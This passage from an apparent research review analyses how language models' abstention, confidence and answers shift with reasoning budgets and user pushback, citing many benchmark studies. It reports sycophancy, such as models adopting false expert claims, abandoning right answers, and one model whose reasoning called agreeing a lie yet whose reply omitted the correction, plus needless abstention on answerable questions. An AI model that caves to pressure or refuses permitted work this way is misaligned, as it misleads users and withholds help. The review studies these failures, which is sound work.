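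Too little reasoning can also make a model withhold a decision when it should make one. In another study, Haiku could ask for more measurements, but it had to work out from the schedule that no time was left to take any. Without thinking, its decisions scored an average of 0.268 points below the best possible. Most of this loss, 0.189 points, came from asking to continue when it should have accepted the sample. Thinking at low effort reduced that part to 0.043, and higher effort brought no detectable further gain. A model that withholds a decision under time pressure may therefore have misjudged how much time was left rather than the evidence.

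Heavy server load can also reduce the time available, without any change to the model or the prompt. When Barazandeh and colleagues increased the number of simultaneous requests to a server running Qwen3-8B from 8 to 56, the share of thinking replies that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 percent. A busy service could therefore change how often users get an answer, even if each model's confidence and threshold stay the same.

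### Questions that more reasoning cannot answer

The best-known evidence against reasoning models comes from *AbstentionBench*, in which Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were trained from. *AbstentionBench* compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models' recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained, was 24 percent lower on average.

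The decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the text before the final question, which removed the numbers. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then gave a definite answer.

Training for correct answers may make models worse at abstaining. The developers of the Tülu 3 family released a model after each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences mostly improved abstention, but training with rewards for answers that a program can check then made it worse. Such rewards may encourage a model to answer every question, much as a benchmark without penalties for wrong answers does. But training on example replies had already made abstention worse on questions with missing context, so the last stage can't be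 the only cause.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget of a single model, s1.1, which separates the effect of reasoning length from that of training. They interrupted the model after 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced an answer. With longer reasoning, its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its abstention on unanswerable ones did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend.

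This is consistent with the results of Jurayj and colleagues, since the models in both experiments answered at least as often when they reasoned for longer. Many of the extra answers on the competition problems were right, but every extra answer to a problem with a missing number is wrong. Models should always abstain on such problems, whatever the budget, so these questions can't test whether coverage should fall when the budget does. They do show that longer reasoning may produce an answer without any new evidence for it. The interruptions by Liu, Liu and colleagues suggested that the models may even have noticed the flaw and then lost track of it.

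The reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the trace as abstention, they also got more false alarms, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself. A system prompt that described when to abstain worked better, raising abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. So at least part of the problem is how readily the models answer, which a prompt can change.

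### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, conclude that larger reasoning budgets make models overconfident. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates its confidence in many findings as low, medium, high or very high, and asked the model to guess each rating. A second test used official ratings of the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer.

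On 300 climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7 percent without reasoning to 45.0 percent with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens. It then fell to 35.7 percent at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7 percent at the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. The first rise is about the size of the sampling error for 300 statements, but the later drop is much larger. On the cancer ratings, reasoning immediately lowered accuracy from 66.9 to 62.4 percent.

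To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared Gemini's average with the experts'. On the climate statements, Gemini's average was 6 percent too high without reasoning and 21.3 percent too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, the excess grew from 15.6 to 35.6 percent.

In this experiment, reasoning made Gemini overrate the strength of the scientific evidence, which matters if people ask it about health or climate. The labels describe how sure scientists are about the climate, not how sure Gemini is that it has chosen the right label. Gemini could be almost certain that the answer is "low confidence", or choose "very high confidence" as a wild guess. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reasoning made Gemini less calibrated in the sense used here, which concerns its confidence in its own answers.

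Web search raised the accuracy of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7 to 89.3 percent. Lacombe and colleagues infer that missing information limits these models more than a lack of reasoning does. Reasoning probably can't supply a fact the model lacks, but the IPCC prints each confidence label in brackets after the statement, so the search may have found the answer itself.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found, by contrast, that reasoning models' confidence estimates became more accurate as their reasoning went on, while those of ordinary models did not. Removing parts of the reasoning showed that exploring alternatives and backtracking helped most. Ordinary models' estimates also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. These results suggest that the kind of reasoning a model does matters more than its length.

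### The lock-in model and its test

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a reason why confidence might rise faster than accuracy. In this lock-in explanation, a language model settles on an answer in the first few tokens of its reasoning. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so most later tokens support that answer. The model then reports high confidence because its reasoning is consistent, although its chance of being right has not changed since the start.

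A fixed confidence threshold would fail if longer reasoning raised a model's confidence but not its accuracy. Suppose a model keeps its first answer, which is right 60 percent of the time, while its confidence rises from 60 to 90 percent as it reasons. With a threshold of 75 percent, it would abstain on every question after brief reasoning and answer every question after long reasoning. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, the model would lose an average of 0.6 points per question after long reasoning.

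Hiremath and Hiremath predicted that calibration error would first fall and then rise as the reasoning budget grew. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 questions with tempting wrong answers, such as faulty syllogisms and counting problems. They varied the budget only through the wording of the prompt, from "answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

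The expected calibration error was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a brief explanation, 0.050 with a step-by-step solution and 0.015 with the longest reasoning. The error rose and then fell, the reverse of the predicted U-shape, and calibration was best with the longest reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that the results do not match a simple U but describe them as partial support for the prediction.

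There is a more serious problem with these numbers. The formula for ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\,\bigr|$$

Without reasoning, the reported overall gap is 0.493, more than ten times the reported ECE. With the longest reasoning, the gap is 0.245 and the ECE is 0.015. The two sets of figures can't both be right for the same responses. If the gaps are correct, calibration error was at least 0.49 without reasoning. The model was still overconfident with the longest reasoning, but by half as much, while accuracy rose from 46 to 74 percent. The lock-in model can't account for the rise in accuracy because it fixes accuracy at the start. It may still describe individual questions. On one syllogism, for example, the model gave the same wrong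 answer with full confidence both without reasoning and with a brief explanation.

The experiment also can't be used to study abstention, because only 574 of 1,368 responses (42 percent) were usable and the discarded ones include refusals and hedges. Removing them would make the model look more confident than it was. The share removed may also have varied with the budget, in which case the four figures describe different sets of questions. Hiremath and Hiremath tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so they have no evidence on how longer reasoning affects it.

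### Bias that longer reasoning does not remove

In the drift diffusion model, more time does little to correct a decision if a bias keeps distorting the evidence. Kraishan's study allows a comparison with language models, which it tested for six human biases using 30 short management scenarios, five per bias. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a number that might anchor an estimate. The bias score is the change in the model's average choice between the two versions, divided by the range of the answer scale. On an 11-point scale, a two-point shift in the direction typical of people gives a score of 0.2.

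No model's bias reliably shrank as it used more reasoning tokens, and reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning. Anchoring was the only bias that clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, though with so few scenarios the result could be chance (*p* = 0.057).

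This resembles the finding that people use group sizes more when something directs them to. But Claude averaged at most 620 reasoning tokens per call and GPT-5.1 only 118, so the study can't show what thousands of tokens would do in those models. The models had no option to abstain, and Kraishan did not measure their confidence. If the bias persists, a confidence threshold would help only if the models became less confident on the scenarios that mislead them.

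### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, so longer reasoning can bring a model closer to the answer, and higher confidence can be justified. When a question depends on recall, longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks and may only produce arguments for a guess. *The Reasoning Tax* found that models continued to benefit from very high effort on AIME problems but gained little from the extra tokens on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that relies more on knowledge. If a question leaves out a necessary number, longer reasoning also gives the model more opportunity to invent one.

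Limiting reasoning can even improve scores on some tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories about what people believe. Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 1,000 tokens raised its score on one set from 0.714 to 0.728, and a limit helped more on harder stories. The best limit differed between models, so a developer couldn't have chosen it in advance. In such cases, a smaller budget doesn't necessarily lead to worse evidence or lower coverage.

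The 24 percent drop in abstention in *AbstentionBench* comes from comparing differently trained models, so it doesn't mean that a given model will abstain 24 percent less if it reasons for longer. Nor will giving a reasoning model less time turn it back into the model it came from. In the experiments that changed only the reasoning budget, the abstention rate on unanswerable mathematics problems stayed flat or declined in two models and showed no consistent pattern in o1.

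Finally, researchers used the word "confidence" for different things.

| Study | What it measured | What happened with longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Jurayj and colleagues | Product of the answer tokens' probabilities | Rose for right answers |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Lowest probability of any answer token | Kept rising after accuracy levelled off |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | A number the model stated afterwards | Exceeded accuracy by less |
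| Lacombe and colleagues | The model's guess at the experts' certainty | Exceeded the experts' labels by more at small budgets |

Once a model has written "so the answer is 204" at the end of long reasoning, 204 is an obvious continuation, and its tokens will have high probabilities whether or not the calculation was right. If the model is forced to answer before it finishes reasoning, token probabilities partly reflect whether it has reached a conclusion, which may be why short budgets produced so many low-confidence answers on the AIME. Token probabilities are therefore more useful for detecting unfinished reasoning than for detecting a mistake in a finished calculation.

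Only two studies, by Jurayj and colleagues and by Nogueira and colleagues, measured coverage at several budgets on questions that the models could answer. Both found that coverage fell as the budget shrank, but in both the researchers applied the confidence threshold themselves and used 30 competition problems. No one has tested whether models lower their own threshold when reasoning is short. An experimenter could do so by stating the payoffs, forcing a response at several budgets, and running each question with and without an option to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues made that last comparison but did not vary the budget.

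## What pushback and insistence do to answers and abstentions

Unlike a smaller reasoning budget, most user pressure doesn't reduce the evidence available to a model. An objection may add a little evidence and a bare "Just tell me!" adds none, so if such messages change a model's replies a lot, something other than evidence must be the cause. Researchers usually attribute these changes to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. But they have mostly measured sycophancy by counting changed answers, and a changed answer can be a mistake, an improvement or a reasonable retreat.

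### Caving, updating and retreating

Suppose a model correctly says that the Lisbon earthquake happened on a Saturday, and is 90 percent sure. The user replies, "No, it was a Sunday." If the model switches to Sunday without good reason, it has caved. If the user has pointed out a real error in its calendar calculation and the model lowers its confidence accordingly, it has made a justified update. If it says "I'm not sure" when its confidence is still well above the threshold for answering, it has abstained needlessly.

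These changes have very different effects on the model's score. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, caving on a right answer loses 4 points, and retreating from it loses 1. Correcting a wrong answer gains 4, and withdrawing it gains 3. A benchmark that counts all four as "flips" can't measure whether the model became better or worse.

Pushback may lower a model's confidence, or it may change the model's response without lowering its confidence. To tell which happened, an experiment must measure confidence after the pushback and give the model an option to abstain. Most of the experiments below do only one of these or neither.

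### How much weight opposing advice gets

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) gave models questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model answered, a second prompt told it what another language model had chosen and how often that adviser was right, from 50 to 100 percent of the time. The model could then change its answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

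The researchers also varied whether the second prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". Unlike a person, a language model has only the text of the conversation to go on, so they could record its confidence in the first answer and then hide that answer from it. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of advice, accuracy and display.

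Bayes' rule again gives the standard for comparison. If an adviser who is right with probability *a* disagrees, the model should multiply the odds that its answer is right by (1 − *a*)/*a*, provided that the two err independently. A model that is 80 percent sure has odds of 4 to 1. If an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, the odds fall to 12 to 7, or 63 percent, and the model should keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence.

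Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1 percent when it was visible. Most changes followed opposing advice, which reversed 85.0 percent of hidden answers and 39.2 percent of visible ones. A visible answer never changed when the adviser agreed or said nothing. Some changes to hidden answers happened only because the model answered the question again and picks its words partly at random.

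The table gives the confidence below which a model should switch answers after opposing advice, and the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Should switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice no more accurate than a coin toss was therefore enough to overturn most answers that Gemma was 70 percent sure of. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, across all levels of accuracy. In the example above, an excess of that size would lower the model's confidence from 80 percent to about 37 percent, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice changed confidence by almost the right amount, with a ratio of 1.095. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues doubt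 that sycophancy is the whole explanation, since a model that simply deferred to others should also give too much weight to agreement.

Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect. With that answer visible and no advice given, Gemma's confidence was about 21 percentage points too high on average. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, so it seems to come from Gemma's tendency to stick to its own answer, not from the presence of an answer in the text.

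In an ordinary chat the first answer is always visible, so the two errors partly cancel. After correcting for the boost from the visible answer, the researchers found that opposing advice still had 2.0 times its proper weight. Yet Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was about 9 points too high, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. A model can therefore look stubborn overall even when it overreacts to criticism.

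Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence without access to its output probabilities.

These results suggest that pushback changes answers at least partly by lowering the model's confidence. But confidence here is the probability that the model will write one letter instead of the other. If training has made models more likely to write the answer that someone else prefers, pushback will lower this probability even if it would not lower another measure of the model's chance of being right. The models also could not abstain, so we don't know how many would have withdrawn their answer instead of reversing it.

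### Yielding when certain and when unsure

A model that isn't sure should be easier to persuade, so Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured uncertainty before any pushback. They asked each question up to 100 times and recorded how the answers spread over ten options. They then gave the model four of the options, waited for its choice, suggested a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked it to make a final decision between the two.

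The table shows how often seven models switched, on average, depending on whether they had given the same answer every time.

| Questions | Same answer every time | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Switching rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0 percent of cases when its answers had been consistent and 77.2 percent when they had varied. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5 and 21.9 percent. Qwen 2.5 32B gave up nearly half of its consistent diagnoses, while Olmo 3.1 32B hardly ever switched on the business questions, whether or not its answers had been consistent.

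Guo, Yan and colleagues call the switches in the first column pure sycophancy, because the model seemed certain and changed its answer anyway. That label is slightly too strong, since a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. If its consistent answers are right only 70 percent of the time, some openness to another suggestion is reasonable even in these cases. The comparison still shows that a flip rate taken over all questions mixes two kinds of behaviour, in proportions that depend largely on how hard the questions are for the model being tested.

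The models also yielded more when the suggestion was more plausible and when the prompt attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. A good Bayesian would do the same, since a physician's opinion is usually better evidence than a stranger's. We can't tell whether the models gave the experts' opinions too much weight, because the prompt did not include how often such experts are right.

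### False claims that raise confidence

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, tracked the confidence of 22 models as well as their answers. They asked 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a sentence endorsing a wrong option, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct". The claim came with the question, before the model had answered, so the setup is closer to the experiments in which people saw other players' choices alongside the moving dots than to pushback in the strict sense.

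Their main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model chose the expert's wrong option. The expert didn't cause all of those answers, because the model had given some of the same wrong answers to the plain question. The last column separates these from the rest.

| Model | Accuracy without claim | Accuracy with claim | Follow rate | Gave that answer anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
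| GPT-5 | 92% | 93% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 10.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 10.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94.0% | 17.7% |

The false claim therefore won over GPT-5 on only 12 questions, less than 1 percent. For GPT-4 the share was 71 percent.

The change in GPT-4's confidence matters more for abstention. The probability it gave to the right answer fell by 0.51 on average, and the probability of the claimed answer rose by 0.69. It was about 95 percent confident in the wrong answers it took from the expert, compared with about 87 percent in its usual right ones. A rule of answering only at 75 percent confidence or higher would have let nearly all of these errors through. In GPT-4.1, the two probabilities moved by only 0.01 and 0.02. Celebi and colleagues have no confidence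 figures for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The false claim made GPT-4's confidence itself misleading. If the claim had only lowered the threshold for answering, GPT-4 would have given more answers but kept low confidence in the wrong ones. To protect such a model, a developer would have to measure its confidence without the user's claim in the prompt.

### Good and bad corrections

Asking "Are you sure?" can be useful if it makes a model find its own mistakes. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted changes from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones. Four models answered 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. In separate copies of each conversation, the user then wrote either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

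| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": spoiled | Corrected | "You are wrong!": spoiled | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude stood by its right answers when the user questioned them but gave up 71 percent of them when the user flatly contradicted them. GPT-5.2 gave up 54 percent when questioned and 23 percent when contradicted. No sensible reading of the two messages as evidence would produce both patterns, which look more like habits tied to particular wordings. A test that used only the question would have ranked the two models in the opposite order from a test that used only the contradiction.

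Raw counts can make a weak model look better than it is. Llama gained six right answers overall after "Are you sure?", but it had far more wrong answers to correct. It corrected 9 percent of its wrong answers and changed 8 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, so whether an answer was right barely affected whether Llama changed it. Gemini corrected 23 percent of its wrong answers and spoiled 1 percent of its right ones, as we would expect from a model that rechecks its work.

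Saadat and Nemzer summarise each model with a robustness score that gives one point for a right answer at each turn. A spoiled answer (right, then wrong) therefore scores the same as a corrected one (wrong, then right), and the score is the average of the accuracy before and after the challenge. They also mark each reply to the challenge as either right or wrong. A model that switched to "I can't be certain" would presumably count as wrong, so some of GPT-5.2's 72 spoiled answers may have been withdrawals.

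In a third copy of the conversation, the user asked for a confidence from 1 to 100 instead of challenging the answer. The score adds that number for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Gemini averaged 69.0, but a model with the same accuracy would get the same average by claiming 100 every time. Since nobody asked for a confidence after the challenge, the benchmark can't show whether "You are wrong!" made Claude less sure or only more agreeable.

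*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) distinguishes good changes of answer from bad ones. It puts 600 multiple-choice items to seven assistants and applies doubt, an appeal to authority or an explicit wrong suggestion, each in three wordings. It also measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The assistants varied widely, and those willing to update were not necessarily selective. Willingness to update corresponds to the criterion and selectivity to *d'*, applied here to changes of mind instead of answers.

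### When right answers are easier to dislodge

In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in medical conversations where the user pushed back four times, more forcefully each time. The user first expressed mild confusion, then repeated a misconception, then offered a personal counterexample and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted.

On open-ended case reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its diagnosis through all four pushbacks in 94 percent of cases, GPT-5 in 83 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16 percent. Sonnet changed more than half of its diagnoses after the first message, which only expressed confusion. On research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", the same three models kept their answers in 39, 17 and 16 percent of cases. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, which may have lowered their results. A different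 judging model found fewer changes in every model.

Most models gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. On the research questions, GPT-5 changed 88 percent of its right answers and 68 percent of its wrong ones, and GPT-4.1 was five times as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. If models held on to answers in proportion to a useful confidence signal, nearly all of them should have been more likely to keep right answers.

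Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are more confident in their wrong answers, but they did not measure confidence. A simpler explanation may be that many of the wrong first answers were "maybe", which OpenAI's models tended to choose and keep. A user who says "But I've seen the opposite" contradicts a "yes" but barely contradicts a "maybe", so a model could keep a wrong "maybe" without being more confident in it.

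The move to "maybe" is also the clearest sign of retreat in these experiments. Kim and colleagues count it as a flip, like a change from "yes" to "no", but the two are very different for someone deciding on a treatment. Still, "maybe" is a proper answer here, like "Unknown" in the logic puzzles. It means that the research is inconclusive, so a model that gives it wrongly has made an error and not just declined to commit itself.

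### Disagreement that goes on

Since repeated objections from one person add little evidence, a model that has withstood the first few should withstand the rest. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this in conversations of up to 25 turns. Another language model played a confidently mistaken user who had to give a new argument each time, usually a fallacious one. The user's opening question assumed something false in half of the conversations, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and a stereotype in the other half. The model was said to collapse if it stated the false assumption as true in its own voice.

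| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In a few of the false-belief collapses, between 2 and 8 per model, the model had never stated the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own. Still, the results from the long conversations are very different from those of the medical study, where Google's models were the most resistant. The models, questions and pressure all differ, so a ranking from one benchmark doesn't carry over to another.

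The total number of collapses would rise from turn 5 to turn 25 even if every message had the same small chance of causing one, because each conversation ends at its first collapse, with no chance for the model to recover. The observed rise therefore doesn't prove that pressure builds up. Either way, a user who keeps arguing will often get the model to collapse.

In models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept its position for several turns and gave in at turn 12. Its reasoning at that turn described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

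In such cases the pressure seems to have acted after the model had worked out its answer, so that its reply no longer matched its best answer. Neither lower confidence nor a lower answering threshold describes this well, because a model that had only become less cautious would have given the answer it thought likelier. The percentages are only a rough guide, since a reasoning trace is not a complete record of how a model reaches its output. Still, they mean that a developer might recover the right answer from the reasoning even when the reply doesn't contain it.

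Reasoning training did not protect the small open model Olmo 3 7B from collapse. The reasoning version collapsed on 62 percent of the stereotype questions, compared with 44 percent for the ordinary chat version. On false beliefs, the rates were nearly equal, at 88 percent for the reasoning version and 90 percent for the chat version.

The model's position weakened most often in turns that used emotional appeals (44.3 percent of them). An emotional appeal, like a bare demand for an answer, is no evidence about whether the answer is right. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening.

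### When the user insists on an answer

Insistence, unlike pushback, starts when the model has abstained or hedged, or would otherwise do so, and the user wants a definite answer. The model can keep abstaining or hedging, give its best guess labeled as a guess, or state a guess as if it were sure. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, a November 2026 study by Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, includes a factual test that comes close to this situation.

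They took hard research questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again with a set of passages. Sometimes the user message also said, "I'm certain the answer is [the model's earlier wrong answer]. Please confirm it." In one condition, the passages were on the topic but contained neither the right answer nor the mistaken one, so abstaining was usually the best reply. In another, they included the right answer. The table's middle column shows how insistence changed the abstention rate in the first condition, and the last column shows how it changed accuracy in the second, both in percentage points.

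| Model | Abstention, passages without the answer | Accuracy, passages with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +41.3 | −12.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +21.1 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.5 | −2.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | close to 0 | −32.9 |

User insistence did not noticeably reduce abstention in any of the four models, and it greatly increased abstention in two. Nemotron answered nearly every question under every condition, so its abstention rate had little room to fall. When the user insisted on a mistaken answer, Nemotron adopted it on 43 percent of the questions it had answered correctly from the same passages without that pressure.

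Pagadala and colleagues note that the rise in abstentions may reflect the user's request for confirmation more than the pressure, because a reply such as "I cannot confirm this from the passages" counts as abstaining. The user also insisted on one particular answer. A user who writes "I don't care, just pick one" would accept any answer, and might well get fewer abstentions.

Some of gpt-oss's extra caution was needless, since its abstention rate rose from 0.4 to 8.3 percent even when it was given the right answer. Of 468 questions it had answered correctly without the user's message, it now abstained on 34, adopted the user's mistake on 19 and gave some other wrong answer on 12. Abstentions were the most common failure, but wrong answers were more harmful. With the same payoffs as before, the 34 abstentions lose 34 points and the 31 wrong answers lose 124.

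The model's own earlier words reduced abstentions more than the user's did. When an earlier assistant turn stated the mistake without hedging ("The answer is ..."), Gemma's abstention rate on passages without the answer fell by 31.9 percentage points. It repeated the mistake on 160 of the 383 questions on which it had abstained without this turn. Similarly, the smaller Gemma 3 model became more confident after seeing its own answer. A model that guesses once under pressure may therefore be less likely to abstain later in the same conversation.

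The researchers recorded only the models' replies, so these results don't show whether the models' confidence changed or their threshold for answering did. The models that abstained more could have become less sure, or more careful with a user who seemed to be mistaken.

### Pressing for an opinion

Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, studied insistence in which the user keeps asking. A simulated user pressed 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese for their opinions on 38 topics. In each five-turn conversation, the user began with an open question, told the model to pick a side on the third turn and became confrontational on the fourth.

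Models that started out balanced rarely stayed that way. In a sample of conversations where the user favoured no side but kept asking, 96 percent of the replies took a position by the fourth turn. Outright refusals were uncommon. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 30 percent of the conversations where the user asked for its opinion, and no other model refused in more than 9 percent.

This user offered no arguments for either side, so its messages contained almost no evidence about the topic. The models must instead have started committing to answers more readily, which in the terms used here looks like a lower threshold. But models usually decline to share an opinion on abortion because of policy, not uncertainty about the answer, so declining isn't abstention in the strict sense. Some of the topics, such as the shape of the Earth, have a settled answer that a model should give at once. A user who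 says "pick a side" may only mean that a tentative view is welcome, which is a good reason to offer one.

Across the conversations that asked for an opinion, the share of replies that matched the user's declared side also rose, from 22 percent on the first turn to 71 percent on the last. A lower threshold for answering can explain why the models abstained less, but not why their answers depended on who was asking.

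In a further test, the user argued for one side without asking for an opinion. When a model had been neutral on a topic, the strongest simulated user won it over in 84 percent of conversations and the weakest in 77 percent. When the model had already taken a side, the figures were 71 and 59 percent. Models were easier to win over when they had been neutral, and how well the user argued mattered less. If the same is true of factual abstentions, a model that has said "I don't know" would be easier to sway than one that has given an answer.

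Researchers could test the effect of insistence directly by adding "Just tell me!" to factual questions that a model has declined to answer, then recording how often it guesses, how often the guesses are right and whether its confidence changes. A rise in confidence would make a doubtful answer look more reliable to the user.

### Instructions and rephrasing

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested telling models not to give in to the user when judging between two parties, one of whom was the user. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still heavily favoured the user under every instruction. GPT-4.1 favoured the user less under most instructions, but "don't be sycophantic" made it significantly biased against the user. An instruction like this shifts the model's general leaning without making it better at telling good objections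 from bad ones. Similarly, the strict instruction in *AgentAbstain* made Claude refuse tasks it should have carried out.

Another approach changes the user's message instead of the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask, Don't Tell* (2026) is about rephrasing a user's claims as questions, so that "It was a Sunday" becomes "Was it a Sunday?" Such wording may matter, since *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person claims, such as "I think the answer is Sunday", drew more agreement than the same claims in the third person.

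Rephrasing a question to remove the user's pressure also removes the user's opinion. Little is lost if the user is a stranger, but the opinion of a historian whose objections are usually right may be the best evidence in the conversation. The rewritten question should then keep that opinion, for example, "A historian says it was a Sunday. Was it?"

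## Rules for abstaining when budgets shrink or users push

Removing the pressure from a user's message helps only if the model then has a good rule for deciding whether to answer. Researchers have developed several such rules, mostly to save computation on long reasoning. They haven't tested these rules on insistent users, but a developer can apply most of them outside the model, where a user's demands have less influence.

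### Quitting when success becomes unlikely

Chow's rule compares the chance that a finished answer is right with a threshold. Davidov and colleagues extend it to unfinished reasoning. In their scoring, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and abstaining scores *r*, a number between 0 and 1. The value of *r* depends on what happens after the model abstains, for example whether a person or a stronger model takes over. At each token, let *V* be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and the reasoning so far. The model stops and abstains as soon as *V* falls below *r*.

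Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving a problem. Halfway through, this chance will have risen to 80 percent or fallen to 20 percent, with equal probability. If *r* is 0.4, a model that never abstains scores 0.5 on average. A model that decides from the question alone also scores 0.5, because it sees no reason to quit. A model that checks halfway finishes the promising attempts and takes 0.4 for the others, so it scores

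$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.8+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.4=0.6$$

The general proof starts at the last token, where the rule gives the larger of *r* and *V*, and works backwards. At each earlier token, the rule either takes *r* because *V* is lower, or continues to a token where the proof has already shown that it does at least as well as the original model. If *V* is exact, the rule therefore scores at least as well on average as always answering or always abstaining.

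The rule can still make a model quit too early. Suppose *V* is 0.35 and the next step will either raise it to 0.7 or reduce it to 0, with equal probability. A model following the rule quits and earns 0.4, but taking one more step before deciding would earn 0.55 on average. The rule falls short here because *V* is calculated as if the model must carry on to the end, without the option of quitting later. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that a single check at a later point can beat their rule in such cases. They also prove that the rule is optimal when the underlying model already answers as well as possible. But their proof implies that such a model's chance of success never changes during its reasoning, so it would never have a reason to quit midway.

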